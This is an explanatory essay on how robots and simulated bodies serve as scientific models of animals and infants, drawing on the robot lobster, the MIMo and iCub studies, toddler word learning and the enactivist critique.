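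Jonas and Kording may have been a little unfair to the methods. They recorded the chip only while the games were starting up, with no one playing, and removed transistors without any hypothesis about what each one did. They acknowledge that the removals would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, and add that neuroscientists can rarely isolate one function of a brain. This is much easier with a robot. Tani's group, for example, could give their crane a series of commands that differed only in colour.

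### A network small enough to explain

Complete access has worked much better on a smaller scale. In 2015 Randall Beer and Paul Williams analysed a simulated agent that moved from side to side while two circles fell towards it, one after the other. The agent had to catch or avoid the second circle depending on whether the circle was larger or smaller than the first, so it had to retain information about the first circle's size. An evolutionary algorithm had set the connections between the agent's few neurons, and nobody knew in advance how it would solve the problem.

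Beer and Williams explained the agent in two ways. They used information theory to show what the decision depends on, tracing information about each circle's size through the agent to find where and when it combined into a decision. They also showed how the agent produces that decision, by treating its state as a point moving through a space and using the agent's equations to work out how the point's path led to catching or avoiding a circle. They could connect the two analyses because both described the same small set of equations.

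Size partly explains why a few neurons are easier to understand than the chip. A person can examine every important path through a few neurons, but not every path through 3,510 transistors or Darwin X's 90,000 units. Students can still understand the chip because engineers built it from parts with separate functions and taught them what those parts are. A network that has learned by itself comes with no such guide and may not divide into parts at all.

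The chip was also unusual because people already knew how it worked, so Jonas and Kording could tell that their analyses had fallen short. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, a commentary on the state of the field, calls this prior knowledge crucial to the experiment. No one has comparable knowledge of Darwin X or the crane, whose builders chose the learning rules but not the final connections. For a network like that, researchers have to test an explanation by using it to predict what will happen when they interfere with the network in a new way.

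### Changing what a large network does

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, large networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. One such model, OpenVLA, has about seven billion adjustable numbers, so nobody can analyse it the way Beer and Williams analysed their agent. Researchers have instead begun to look inside these networks for patterns they can change.

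Vision-language-action models are built from language models, and Bear Häon, Kaylene Stocking and colleagues made use of this in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). They compared patterns of activity inside the network with its representations of words, and found some patterns that corresponded to ideas such as speed or direction. Without any further training, they then strengthened these patterns while the robot was working, which changed how it moved, both in simulation and on a physical arm.

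Their experiment tests whether a pattern affects behaviour, which a plot of principal components can't show. If increasing a pattern related to speed changes how fast the arm moves, the pattern must have some influence on the movement and isn't just a by-product, as the chip's apparent sensitivity to brightness was. Tani's group could run the same test on the crane by taking its state for "push left red cone", shifting it along the colour dimension and seeing whether the robot goes to a blue cone instead.

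Even so, changing a network's behaviour requires much less knowledge than explaining it. A driver can control a car's speed with the pedal while knowing nothing about the engine. Häon and colleagues could likewise alter an arm's movements without explaining how the network recognises a cup or determines where to put the fingers.

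## Must the robot be physical, or will a simulated body do?

Researchers can read every unit of a network just as easily when it controls a simulated arm as when it controls a metal one, so access to internal variables is no reason to build a physical robot. The case for hardware has to rest on the body and its surroundings. Hoffmann and Pfeifer argue that a robot has no reality gap because it is exposed to "real physics and real sensory stimulation". But their main example of an otherwise impossible experiment used a simulated fetus in a simulated uterus, surrounded by simulated fluid. How much this weakens their argument depends on how badly errors in simulators distort researchers' conclusions.

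### A robot lobster in moving water

Lobsters can track a smell to its source, and in the 1990s a group at Woods Hole in Massachusetts used a robot to study how they do it. One theory was that a lobster compares the strength of the odour at its two antennules, the small antennae it smells with, and turns towards the stronger side. Researchers had tried rules of this kind in many computer simulations, and the simulated animals could find the source by following them. Thomas Consi, who worked on the robot, told MIT News that it was a step better than computer modelling "because you are able to give your model real-world stimuli".

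*Invertebrate-Inspired Sensory-Motor Systems and Autonomous, Olfactory-Guided Exploration* (Grasso, 2001) describes a robot that matched a lobster in size, speed and sensor spacing, with sensors about as quick and precise as the animal's. It ran on wheels because the theory made no claim about legs. The group tested it under the same conditions as real lobsters, except that they used a synthetic tracer instead of food extract.

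The robot did much worse than people had expected from the simulations. Even the robots that reached the source of a turbulent plume took very inefficient paths compared with animals. *Can robots make good models of biological behaviour?* (Webb, 2001) concludes that the experiment ruled out the theory that lobsters steer by instantaneous differences between their antennules.

The simulations had gone wrong in their treatment of the water. Whether an odour spreads smoothly depends on the Reynolds number:

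Reynolds number = length × speed ÷ viscosity

In the Reynolds number, the length is the scale of interest and the speed is that of the fluid. The odour stays in one continuous cloud when the number is below 1 and starts to break up above 1. The higher the number, the more turbulent the flow. The viscosity of water is about one millionth of a square metre per second, so a current of 5 centimetres per second has a Reynolds number of about 5,000 over a length of 10 centimetres. A lobster in that current meets separate patches of odour with clean water between them, although a five-minute average of the same plume looks smooth.

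Some made-up numbers show how turbulence defeats the two-antennule rule. In a smooth simulated plume, the left antennule might always read 6 and the right always 5, so the robot correctly turns left every time. In turbulent water, suppose that each antennule reads 60 when a patch of odor reaches it and 0 otherwise, and that this happens 10% of the time on the left and 8.3% on the right. The averages are still 6 and 5. But if the patches arrive independently, the two readings differ only 17% of the time, and in 45% of those cases the right one is higher. The robot could recover the averages by waiting, but lobsters don't seem to do that. Grasso, Consi and colleagues (2000), in *Biomimetic robot lobster performs chemo-orientation in turbulence*, point out that lobsters reach the source faster than averaging would allow.

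The group also learned about the plume from the robot, which behaved differently in different parts of it even though its rule never changed. A biologist who saw a lobster do this might conclude that the animal had switched strategy, when only the water had changed.

A better simulation could have exposed the same flaw. Biologists had known since the early 1980s that natural odour plumes are patchy, but the modellers had left this out. Grasso suggests filming dye in a real plume under laser light and letting simulated animals search the film. *Behavioral observations and computer simulations of blue crab movement* did this and found that smell combined with a sense of the current was enough to explain how efficiently the crabs moved. But a real lobster or robot stirs the water as it moves, and a filmed plume can't respond to that. Grasso therefore recommends weeding out hopeless rules in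 simulation and using robots for the final test.

Webb argues more generally that people who simulate an environment include only what they already believe is relevant. A real tank of flowing water has turbulence even if the experimenter doesn't think it matters. People can also adjust a simulation until their theory works, perhaps without noticing.

### Real physics at the wrong scale

However, a robot may face different physics from the animal it models. Webb mentions a robot model of a nematode, a tiny worm that finds food by moving up chemical gradients. The robot was tested with a light source instead of a chemical. This is reasonable for a worm a millimetre long that crawls at a fifth of a millimetre per second, because its Reynolds number is about 0.2 and odours reach it as smooth gradients. But if the Woods Hole group had tested their robot lobster with a lamp, it would have had the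 same fault as the simulations, despite being physical.

Size can cause a similar problem. Duke University's *Robotic fish unlocks secrets of the brain-body connection* describes research on zebrafish larvae, which use sight to hold their position in flowing water. The researchers observed the larvae, then simulated them, then built a robot called ZBot, which swam up a Swiss river. Grasso recommends this order. But a larva is 4 millimetres long. At 1 centimetre per second, it has a Reynolds number of 40, while a robot a hundred times as long and ten times as fast would have one of 40,000. A river is a good test of whether the visual control can cope with real light and currents, but a robot of that size can show much less about how a larva pushes against the water.

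Physical robots are also often cruder than simulated ones. Webb notes that a two-wheeled robot is a simpler model of movement than a simulated six-legged animal, even though the robot has to deal with real friction and bumps.

### What simulated bodies make possible

The biggest advantage of simulated bodies for developmental research is that they can grow. According to JST's *Concluding Remarks*, one Japanese project built a whole series of robots, each for a particular problem at a particular age, from before birth to after the first birthday. Kuniyoshi led the development of another, Noby, which SBS's *Robot baby 'born' in Japan* describes as 71 centimetres tall and 7.9 kilograms, with 600 touch sensors. Noby has the body of a nine-month-old and can't grow. Two robots built to represent different ages are also likely to differ in their motors, skin and wiring, so if the older one learned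 faster, its age might not be the reason. JST's *infant simulator* avoids this problem with a program that generates a fetus or infant of any age.

Simulation also saves time. Training the 90 models that Philipp and colleagues taught to roll over would have taken more than ten days nonstop on a single robot, with someone putting it on its back again after every roll. A simulator can run faster than real time and train many copies at once. Learning on hardware can still be quick, as the walker built at MIT usually learned in about ten minutes.

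Simulated experiments are also easy to repeat exactly, as Vaculinova and Hoffmann did when they repeated the caregiver's movements. A physical robot's motors warm up and its skin wears out, so no two runs are quite the same. But infants vary at least as much, and we are unlikely to learn much about them from a result that disappears when conditions change slightly. Simulations should therefore include some deliberate variation.

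### What became of the fetus robot

The fetus that Hoffmann and Pfeifer discuss was simulated, but they mention that a physical version was under development. Hiroki Mori, who had created the simulated fetus with Kuniyoshi, led that project at Osaka University. The robot, Fetusoid35, represents a fetus at 35 weeks. Mori reports in *Development and validation of a fetus and preterm infant robot* that the team had built a robot by the time the project ended in March 2014. It weighed 2.5 kilograms and was 46 centimetres long, with a 3D-printed body based on the shape of a real fetus and artificial muscles driven by compressed air. Mori planned to compare what the robot sensed in a uterus-like environment with what it sensed during the kind of care given to premature infants, and to run the simulated fetus's nervous system in the physical body.

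It is unclear whether either experiment took place. Hoffmann and Pfeifer still described the robot as under development in 2018. Mori later moved to Waseda University, where a laboratory page describes the fetal research as computer simulation. Researchers can set the simulated body's size and mass for any week of pregnancy, which makes it much more flexible than a robot fixed at 35 weeks would be. Kuniyoshi is also continuing to work with a "human fetus model", and a project running from 2025 to 2027 includes internal organs such as the heart and lungs.

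Even so, hardware could have been especially informative for the fetus, because the main results depend on a fluid, as they did with the lobster. In Yamada and colleagues' simulation, the uterus produced a clearer body map because amniotic fluid pressed on a whole arm at once. A hand 3 centimetres wide moving at 10 centimetres per second through a fluid like water has a Reynolds number of about 3,000. Real fluid would swirl around it, and the pressure might vary more across the skin than it did in the simulation. The touch signals from the arm would then be less correlated, and the advantage of the uterus might shrink. A robot arm with pressure-sensitive skin, moving in a tank of water, would be enough to check this.

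### One infant's movements in several bodies

López and colleagues came closer to directly comparing physical and simulated robots when they replayed a six-month-old's movements on several bodies. They combined views from several cameras to get the infant's positions in three dimensions, then transferred the movements to EMFANT, MIMo, the real iCub and a simulated iCub called pyCub.

The average position error was below 10 centimetres, or 15% of the infant's height, for every body, and only 4.6 millimetres, or 0.7%, for MIMo. MIMo also reproduced the directions from the centre of the body to the hands and feet most accurately, with an average error of about 2 degrees, compared with more than 5 degrees for the others.

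The real iCub fitted less well mainly because its body can't change. López and colleagues scaled its positions down so that the distance from hip to neck matched the infant's, but this left the proportions of a four-year-old. For example, if the infant measures 20 centimetres from hip to neck and has 24-centimetre legs, while the robot's legs are 1.5 times its hip-to-neck distance, the scaled-down robot has 30-centimetre legs. With its leg stretched out, its foot is then 6 centimetres too far from the hip, even if every joint angle is perfect. The real robot also can't bend beyond the limits of its joints.

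The method of transferring the infant's posture also favoured MIMo. López and colleagues calculated the iCub's joint angles from the infant's posture, but they pulled MIMo's body until its joints were as close as possible to the infant's. For MIMo, the program was therefore directly minimising the error they then reported.

The simulated iCub has the same proportions as the real one, and it also had larger position errors than MIMo and EMFANT, so the differences come from body shape and not from a reality gap. These figures show how much it matters to have a body of the right shape, but they are little help in deciding whether that body should be physical.

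López and colleagues then asked how similar the three bodies' sensations were, using only the simulated versions. They divided the recordings into short stretches of time and summarised the touch, proprioception and vision in each. Using principal component analysis, they reduced these summaries to a few main patterns, then rotated and scaled the patterns from different bodies to line them up. The correlation between bodies was about 0.4, compared with less than 0.2 for shuffled data. Squaring these correlations suggests that two bodies share roughly 16% of the variation, compared with less than 4% for shuffled data.

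They also tested how well a program could apply what it had learned from one body's sensations to another's. Their index is the average accuracy for the worst-matched pair of bodies, so it is high only if learning transfers well between every pair of the three. It levelled off at 19%, which is hard to judge without knowing how accurate guessing would be.

These results suggest that broad patterns, such as when the hands are busy or the legs are moving, carry over from one body to another, but that most of the detail depends on the particular body. Some of the disagreement could come from differences other than shape, because EMFANT sensed the lengths of 162 muscles, while the iCub sensed joint angles, and the researchers used a different method to move each body. Replaying the movements on MIMo at several sizes, with the same sensors and method each time, would isolate the effect of the body's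 dimensions. In the meantime, a finding that holds in all three bodies deserves more trust than one from a single body. Webb cites the biologist Richard Levins for the same advice about models in general.

Matching the infant's position more closely did not guarantee a closer match in touch. López and colleagues compared the touches in each simulated body with the self-touches that experts had noted while watching the videos of the infant. The simulated iCub came closest, ahead of MIMo, although the iCub's posture was less accurate. For instance, 13% of the iCub's left-hand touches were on the left leg, compared with 9% for the infant. Touch is very sensitive to small errors in position, because a hand 4 millimetres above a knee doesn't feel the knee.

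The researchers understandably left the real iCub out of the touch test to protect its brittle hands, but this meant they didn't make the comparison that would best measure the reality gap. The real and simulated iCubs have the same design, so replaying gentle movements on both and comparing what their skins register would show how far the simulator can be trusted. The physical robot's most distinctive contribution to the study was visual. López and colleagues put it in the posture of a 25-week-old infant looking at its own hand, and its cameras showed that the hand filled most of the view.

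### Checking simulated touch with paint

Vaculinova and Hoffmann checked simulated touch against the physical world, using the paint an actor left on a doll. Video couldn't confirm many of the contacts, because the caregiver's arms and chest hide them. The researchers compared the painted areas with the simulated touches by eye and didn't score the overlap. Paint also can't show how hard or how long the actor touched each spot, so the test doesn't check the forces and durations that the simulator records.

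The simulation failed mainly at the head, partly because of the markers on the doll and the spherical shape of MIMo's head. More generally, it failed because both MIMo and the caregiver are rigid.

A rigid sphere touches a rigid arm at a single point. A soft arm gives way, so the contact spreads over an area. If a sphere of radius r sinks a distance d into a flat, soft surface, the patch of contact has a radius of

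√(2 × r × d − d²)

A newborn's head has a radius of about 5.6 centimetres. If it sinks in by half a centimetre, the contact patch is about 4.6 centimetres across. MIMo's program approximates this by spreading each touch to neighbouring sensors, but there must first be a touch to spread, so if the head is a millimetre above the arm, the sensors register nothing.

Gaps like this are common between rigid bodies because a few points of contact can support their whole weight. A real baby sinks into the arms until they support its head, back and legs together. Vaculinova and Hoffmann suggest adding soft materials in future versions. This would slow the simulation, because MIMo gets much of its speed from using rigid parts with simple shapes.

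A physical robot would also need the right softness. A baby robot with a hard plastic head would nestle no better than MIMo, though one with soft urethane skin like Noby's might do better. The paint test shows that researchers can sometimes check a simulation with an actor, a doll and a camera instead of building a robot.

### When hardware is worth the trouble

A physical robot is most useful when a theory depends on what information is available in the surroundings. For example, the theory that lobsters follow differences in chemical concentration assumes that real water contains differences they can use, and simulated water can't confirm this. The same is true of theories about how much a bee can learn from optical flow or a fetus from fluid pressure. A recording of the real surroundings is sometimes enough, if the agent's movements don't change them much.

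Questions about materials also tend to need physical parts. The fingertips that mould themselves to a cup, the coffee grains that jam around an egg and the feet that scrub along a ramp all work through friction and deformation. Simulators often model these poorly, so a researcher who relies on one is assuming much of the answer.

By contrast, a physical robot adds little to a study of why a network applies a rule to its exceptions, or to a comparison of the same body at one month and at nine months.

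Between these extremes, a simulated comparison is more trustworthy if an error in the simulator would affect both sides equally. Philipp and colleagues compared rolling in stronger and weaker bodies on the same simulated floor. If the floor was too slippery, it was too slippery for all of them, so their ranking might well be right even if the speeds were wrong. Yamada and colleagues compared a fetus in fluid with one on a bed. An error in simulating the fluid would affect only one side and could create the difference they found, so their result needs a physical check more urgently.

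Before building anything, researchers can vary the simulation settings they are unsure of, such as friction, stiffness or the way a fluid presses on skin, across their plausible ranges. If the result stays the same, a physical robot is unlikely to give a different one unless the simulation leaves out something important, as the simulated plumes did. If the result changes, the researchers know which physical property to measure, and may need to build only a hand or a patch of skin to do so.

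## When does a result from a robot count as evidence about humans?

A robot that behaves like an infant may do so in a way that no infant does. MIMo's ways of rolling over resembled infants', for instance, but it learned them from a reward that no infant receives. Miller and Arcediano, psychologists who experiment on live animals, use a crate of bottles to warn against reading too much into robots. The crate holds four rows of three bottles. Someone can find the total by counting, by multiplying four by three, or by adding the number of tops to the number of bottoms and halving the result. Every method gives twelve, so the right answer doesn't show which one the person used.

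Their warning appeared in 2001 among the commentaries on Webb's paper about robot models of animals. Webb, who builds robot crickets to study how real ones find a singing mate, calls the problem underdetermination, meaning that two systems can behave alike but work by different mechanisms. Similar behaviour alone is therefore not enough to make a robot evidence about people. An experiment with the iCub is a good test case because the researchers later tried the same thing with toddlers.

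### A robot learns the word "modi"

Toddlers often hear the name of something they can't see. The psychologist Dare Baldwin found that they can still connect the name with the right object if they hear it while attending to the place where the object was. An earlier computer model explained this with a map of space that linked the name to the object. The model then stored the link in a separate memory that contained no locations. But it did not specify whether a location on the map was a place in the room or a direction relative to the child's body.

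A robot must turn its eyes and head to see anything, so its builders have to decide whether to use its body in the model. Morse, Benitez and colleagues (2015) did so in *Posture Affects How Robots and Infants Map Words to Objects*. They gave the iCub robot a network with one group of units for words, one for what its cameras saw and one for its posture, meaning the angles of its eyes, head and torso. Connections between units that were active together became stronger. The word units and the visual units had no direct connections to each other, so activity could pass between them only through the posture units.

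The experimenters twice showed the robot a red ball 25 centimetres to one side and a yellow cup 25 centimetres to the other. Then they cleared the table, had the robot look at the side where one of the objects had been, and said "modi". After showing it each object once more, they put both in a new place and said "modi" again to see which one the robot would reach for.

Suppose the ball was always on the left. Seeing it there links the colour red with the posture for looking left, and hearing "modi" while looking left links the word with the same posture. When the robot hears the word again, activity spreads from the word to the posture and on to red. The robot then turns towards the red object, wherever it is now.

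Morse and colleagues ran five versions, each with 20 fresh networks that they tested four times:

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Named object chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 71% |
| 2 | The objects were on opposite sides the first time the robot saw them | 46% |
| 3 | The robot stood up, or sat down, only for the naming | 42% |
| 4 | The robot could see the named object during the naming, but on the other object's usual side | 36% |
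| 5 | As in experiment 4, but the robot also stood up or sat down for the naming | 61% |

Guessing would give 50%, and only the first result differs reliably from that. (The paper also gives 42% for experiment 4, apparently by repeating the figure for experiment 3.) The robot did worse when its posture changed in experiment 3 because the word and the object no longer shared a posture. Changing posture helped in experiment 5 because the new posture had no link to the wrong object. But the difference between experiments 4 and 5 is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in just one direction. A two-sided test gives a P value of about 0.07.

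### Seven questions to ask about a model

Webb describes models along seven dimensions, each of which amounts to a question. Here is how the iCub study answers them:

| Dimension | Question | The iCub study |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the model test or generate hypotheses about a real living system? | Yes, about how toddlers learn names |
| Level | What are its basic units? | Groups of simplified neurons |
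| Generality | How many real systems does it apply to? | Toddlers in one kind of task; possibly adults |
| Abstraction | How much does it leave out? | A great deal: software recognises the word, and colour largely stands in for sight |
| Structural accuracy | Does it work the way the real system works? | Unknown |
| Match | Does it behave like the real system? | Yes, in experiment 1 |
| Medium | What is it made of? | A physical robot with a software network |

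Webb says these are meant to help researchers describe and justify their choices, which depend on what they want to find out. She was replying to a commentator who took them for "acid tests". They also shouldn't be added up into a total score.

The dimensions are useful mainly because people confuse them. An abstract model isn't necessarily general, though many assume it is. Logical reasoning, for example, is abstract but rare. Even a detailed model of the electrical properties of nerve-cell membranes is general, because those properties are common to a huge range of animals. A lower-level model isn't necessarily more accurate either, though others assume it is. If Morse and colleagues had built their network from realistic neurons, it would have been at a lower level but still wrong about toddlers if toddlers don't link words to objects through posture.

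Match and structural accuracy matter most here. Hoffmann and Pfeifer assume that robots and people share underlying principles. That is a claim about structural accuracy, so a good match in behaviour is not enough to establish it.

### Why success proves less than failure

Miller and Arcediano say researchers can reject a model that fails to behave like the animal, but have no grounds for accepting one that succeeds. They think models are useful mainly because they suggest new experiments on living subjects.

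A robot's failure does not conclusively refute the theory it tests. Webb points out that the measurements of the animal may be wrong, and that modellers can usually rescue a favourite theory with a small adjustment. The robot's parts may also be to blame. Irene Pepperberg, known for her research on parrots, suggests this may explain why the robot lobster tracked smells badly, even though its sensors closely matched the animal's.

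Success can also count for more than Miller and Arcediano allow. Webb argues that a match supports a hypothesis to the extent that such similar behaviour would be unlikely to have a completely different cause. Bayes' theorem makes this precise:

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability if it is false)

Suppose someone thinks the odds are 1 to 4 that toddlers link words to objects through posture. If a robot reproduces a finding psychologists already knew, and that finding is just as likely under rival theories, the odds stay at 1 to 4. But if a new result has an 80% chance under the posture theory and only a 20% chance under its rivals, observing it multiplies the odds by four and makes them even. Nobody knows the real probabilities. If the builders adjust their robot until it matches the data, the match is weak evidence, because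 they might have been able to adjust a wrong model to match just as well.

In *Research, robots, and reality*, another of the 2001 commentaries, Niebur, Elhilali and colleagues complained that robots had produced almost no evidence of the more valuable kind. They worked between biology and robotics and wanted the method to succeed, but they called it a one-way street in which engineers took ideas from biology and gave very little back. They were not sure that any robot had led to a non-trivial prediction that biologists then confirmed in animals. They also knew of many groups that had built one robot and then gone back to computer models, probably because building robots was slow and expensive.

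Webb replied with examples, including a ball-catching robot built by Thomas Sugar and Michael McBeath. According to their theory, a fielder runs so that the image of the ball keeps rising in a straight line. When they built the robot, they realised that the theory didn't specify whether the eyes stay still or follow the ball. Following the ball worked better when the robot's measurements were noisy, and they then found that human fielders seem to do the same. This example may not satisfy Niebur and colleagues, since it is hardly surprising that fielders keep their eyes on the ball.

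Another of Webb's examples has held up better. Neil Burgess and colleagues built a robot with a network model of the rat's hippocampus, and predicted that rats would have cells that respond to a wall at a particular distance and in a particular direction. Nobody had confirmed this by 2001, but in 2009 a group that included Burgess reported such cells in rats. This is a non-trivial prediction about an animal, but it came mostly from the network and could have been made with a simulation. The robot showed that the network could find its way using real camera images.

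### What a robot can rule out

A successful robot can also refute the claim that a behaviour requires a particular mechanism. Hoffmann and Pfeifer call this an existence proof and consider robots well suited to providing it. An example from human movement concerns the way people slow down in bends when they draw. The hand's speed along the line follows

speed = k ÷ ∛curvature

where k is a constant, so in a bend eight times as tight the hand moves at half the speed. Researchers call this the two-thirds power law, after an equivalent formula for the rate of turning. It is so regular that it might be a rule built into the nervous system.

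Stefan Schaal and Dagmar Sternad tested this with a robot arm that had seven degrees of freedom. They made each joint swing back and forth in a simple rhythm based on measurements of people, without programming in the law. The robot's hand followed the law closely when drawing small shapes, but departed from it when drawing large ones, in the same way as people do. Smooth joint movements can therefore produce the law, so the law is not good evidence that the brain contains such a rule. The shared departures strengthen the case, since a built-in rule would not obviously predict them.

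Webb makes the same argument about chimpanzees, which follow another animal's gaze. Some psychologists took this as a sign that chimpanzees understand what others can see or know. If a robot with no such understanding followed gazes just as well, gaze-following alone would no longer be good evidence of that understanding. Pepperberg adds that showing an animal could manage without some mechanism doesn't show that it does. Evolution reuses old parts (the circuits for speech may descend from circuits for gesture), so the real mechanism may be clumsier than one an engineer would choose.

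Marin and Oullier doubted that robots could model human development at all. A baby may take ten steps one day, none for two days and five a week later, because its strength, motivation and surroundings keep changing and affecting one another. They thought a robot could capture only a snapshot of this. The version of MIMo that grows partly addresses their objection, though researchers have so far used it mainly to compare separate ages.

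### The same game with toddlers

Morse and colleagues tested their robot's predictions on 64 toddlers of about 16 months, with 16 in each of four experiments. Each toddler repeatedly saw two objects, a clear cube with beads inside and a blue toy garlic press, on opposite sides of a table. The experimenter then hid them in two buckets, tapped one bucket and said "modi" three times while looking into the child's eyes. After showing the child both objects again, she put them together in a container in the middle and asked for the modi.

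Each toddler sat or stood on a parent's lap. In two of the experiments, the parent changed the child's posture only for the naming. All the toddlers sat during the final test, which had four questions about the modi mixed with four about familiar toys, such as a banana and a duck.

| Situation during naming | Robot | Toddlers |
|---|---|---|
| Objects out of sight, same posture | 71% | 71% |
| Objects out of sight, new posture | 42% | 41% |
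| Named object on the other one's side, same posture | 36%, not reliably below chance | Reliably below chance |
| Named object on the other one's side, new posture | 61%, not reliably above chance | Not reliably above chance, but better than with the same posture |

The first row adds little, since psychologists already knew that toddlers could do this. The second and fourth rows contain the new predictions, and both came true. The earlier model made no prediction about posture, so these results are the kind of evidence Niebur and colleagues had found missing.

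The robot's match to the pattern in the toddlers' scores is more impressive than its match to the percentages. Morse and colleagues report that the toddlers' scores were within 2% of the robot's, but they got this agreement using the learning rate that best fitted the children's data. A rate about eight times higher gave the same pattern with different percentages.

Earlier work also made the prediction less surprising. Linda Smith, who co-wrote the study, had found with Esther Thelen and others in 1999 that standing babies up partway through Piaget's hiding game made them less likely to search in the old hiding place. The robot added a link between posture and learning names, and a mechanism by which a change of posture would sometimes hurt and sometimes help.

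### Which explanations survive?

The simplest rival explanation is that standing up mid-game distracts a toddler. That would explain why the change made learning worse when the objects were hidden, but not why it improved learning when the named object was on the wrong side. But each experiment had only 16 children, so a larger replication would be worthwhile, especially of the improvement.

Two other explanations fit all the results. Standing up may mark the start of a new episode in memory, so that whatever happens next has weaker links to what came before. Or the toddler may remember how the table looked, since a child who stands up sees it from higher up. Morse and colleagues acknowledge that posture changes could work in other ways.

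The robot's design suggests how to separate these explanations. Its network registers only the angles of the eyes, head and torso. If the experimenters raised the table by as much as the child's head rose, those angles would barely change, so the model predicts that the toddler would learn the name as well as if it had stayed seated. If standing up starts a new episode, the toddler should fail to learn the name even with the table raised. To separate the effect of posture from that of the view, the experimenters could turn the child's chair slightly, so that the child had to turn its head further to see the same thing.

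The two models differ more deeply in what happens after the child has learned the name. In the robot, "modi" is never connected directly to the ball, and activity between them always passes through posture. In the earlier model, the name and the object end up in a memory of their own. The toddlers could find the modi in a new place, but both models can do that too, so that result can't distinguish between them.

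A larger vocabulary might show whether toddlers link names to objects through posture, as the robot does. If the robot learns two names while looking left, each name should activate the same posture and therefore both objects. Toddlers soon know hundreds of words and must have heard many of them in very similar postures, but they don't generally mix them up for that reason. They may therefore use posture to form a link and then store it in some other way. An experimenter could test this by teaching a toddler "modi" with a toy on the left, then repeatedly showing a different toy there without naming it. If the link still depends on posture, the child should begin to confuse the two toys.

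None of these predictions requires a physical robot. The important step was deciding what "location" means for a learner with a movable head, and someone programming a simulated iCub would have had to decide that too.

Robots can also test ideas about infants by taking an infant's place. Paul Ruvolo, Daniel Messinger and Javier Movellan found in 2015 that four-month-olds seemed to time their smiles so that their mothers smiled as much as possible while they smiled little. The researchers couldn't tell a baby to change when it smiled, so they programmed a childlike robot to use the babies' timing with university students. The students smiled a lot while the robot smiled little. This confirms that the timing has this effect on adults, but not that babies are aiming for it.

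### Learning from a child's own camera

The iCub learned one word with two objects on a bare table. Another way to study word learning is to train a network on what a child saw and heard. Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues did this in 2024 with recordings from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They used about 61 hours of video with transcribed speech, roughly 1% of the child's waking life.

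Their network turned each image and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training made the lists more alike when the image and utterance had occurred together, and less alike when they had not. To test a word such as "ball", the researchers gave the network four pictures and checked which one it matched most closely to the word. It was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A network trained on the same images and utterances, paired at random, did little better than guessing. In 2025 Vong and Lake extended the work to recordings from three children and found that networks could learn words from each child's experience, although the results varied among the children.

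This method can test whether the words and sights in a child's life contain enough information to learn from. A robot in a laboratory can't test this, because its experimenters choose what it sees and hears. Many theorists have argued that children need built-in assumptions about what words mean, but the video network learned some words without any. However, this result also has an underdetermination problem. It shows that one kind of learning could work on this material, but it doesn't show that children learn that way.

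The network also resembles the kitten that rode in Held and Hein's trolley. The child decided where to look and what to pick up, and the network received the results. It can't turn its head to find out what someone is talking about, and it has no muscles or posture. A researcher therefore can't use it to find out what would have happened if the child had stood up, but can test this with a robot in a minute.

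The two methods could be combined to study the posture effect. Researchers could record what toddlers see while sitting and standing in the modi experiment, and train a video network on the recordings. If the network made the toddlers' mistakes without any information about posture, the change of view would be enough to explain them. If it didn't, the case for posture would be stronger.

### A robot with nothing at stake

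Some researchers in the enactive school think that all these machines lack something basic. The school holds that minds grow out of the activity by which living things keep themselves alive. Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2003 that a closed loop between sensors and motors doesn't give a robot goals of its own. The iCub reached for the ball because of its connections, and nothing would have happened to it if it had reached for the cup. But a bacterium that swims towards sugar will fall apart without food, so sugar is good for it whatever an observer may think.

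In 2009, Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke turned this argument into two requirements for artificial agents. The agent must produce and maintain itself as a distinct thing, and it must regulate its interactions with the world to stay within the limits of its survival. Enactivists call such an existence precarious because the agent's parts would decay if its activity stopped. Froese and Ziemke propose building robots, or at least simulated agents, that exist under these conditions.

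An obvious reply is that evolution gave the bacterium its tendencies, much as engineers gave the iCub its own. Enactivists answer that what matters is that the bacterium's activity is keeping it in existence now, not where its tendencies came from.

Experiments have only partly reproduced a living thing's need to stay stable to survive. In 2000 Di Paolo simulated wheeled robots whose artificial neurons changed their connections only when their activity rose above or fell below a preferred range. An evolutionary algorithm selected robots that approached lights and also kept their neurons within that range. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right light sensors. The robots at first turned away from lights, which pushed their neurons out of range and set off changes in the connections. Some of them eventually approached lights again, although they had not evolved with swapped sensors. The experiment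 shows that a need for internal stability can help an agent adapt. But Di Paolo chose the preferred range, and a robot whose neurons left it did not die.

EcoBot-II, built in Bristol in the 2000s, had more at stake. Bacteria in its fuel cells digested dead flies and produced enough electricity for it to creep towards a light in short bursts for about 12 days. Without flies it would have stopped, but unlike a starved animal, it would have stayed intact and could have started again when fed. Neither robot had anything like a child's abilities, so these experiments don't show whether having something at stake changes how a learner acquires words.

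The psychologist John Pickering had made a similar demand in his commentary on Webb's paper, saying that robots would have to build themselves to be plausible models of living things. Webb replied that modelling a living system doesn't require creating one. A robot that created itself might even be a worse model, because researchers might not understand it any better than they understand the animal.

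In 2009 Webb urged researchers to model particular real animals instead of inventing artificial ones, or "animats". *Some virtues of modeling with both hands* supports this view. It compares modeling an invented mechanism to working with one hand tied behind one's back, because researchers can check whether the model behaves correctly but can't compare its parts with those of the real animal.

Bullock's *In Defense of the Abstracted Animat* argues that this advice is too narrow. His example is the Hawk–Dove game, a model from evolutionary biology in which Hawks fight over food and Doves back down. A population of Doves settles its disputes with the least harm, yet Hawks can invade it and make everyone worse off. Biologists learned from the model how fragile cooperation can be, even though it doesn't describe hawks, doves or any other species. A simple robot that has to keep itself going could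 likewise show what follows from precariousness in general.

Such a robot would still not show that precariousness matters for a toddler learning "modi". The iCub had nothing at stake, yet its behavior correctly predicted what toddlers would do. Whether it understood the word is a separate question, much like the dispute over whether the body is part of cognition. Enactivists could make their claim testable by predicting a difference in what toddlers learn, such as learning the names of foods more readily before a meal than after. But an ordinary learning program with a variable for hunger would predict that too, so they would need a result that depends on the learner's existence really being at risk.
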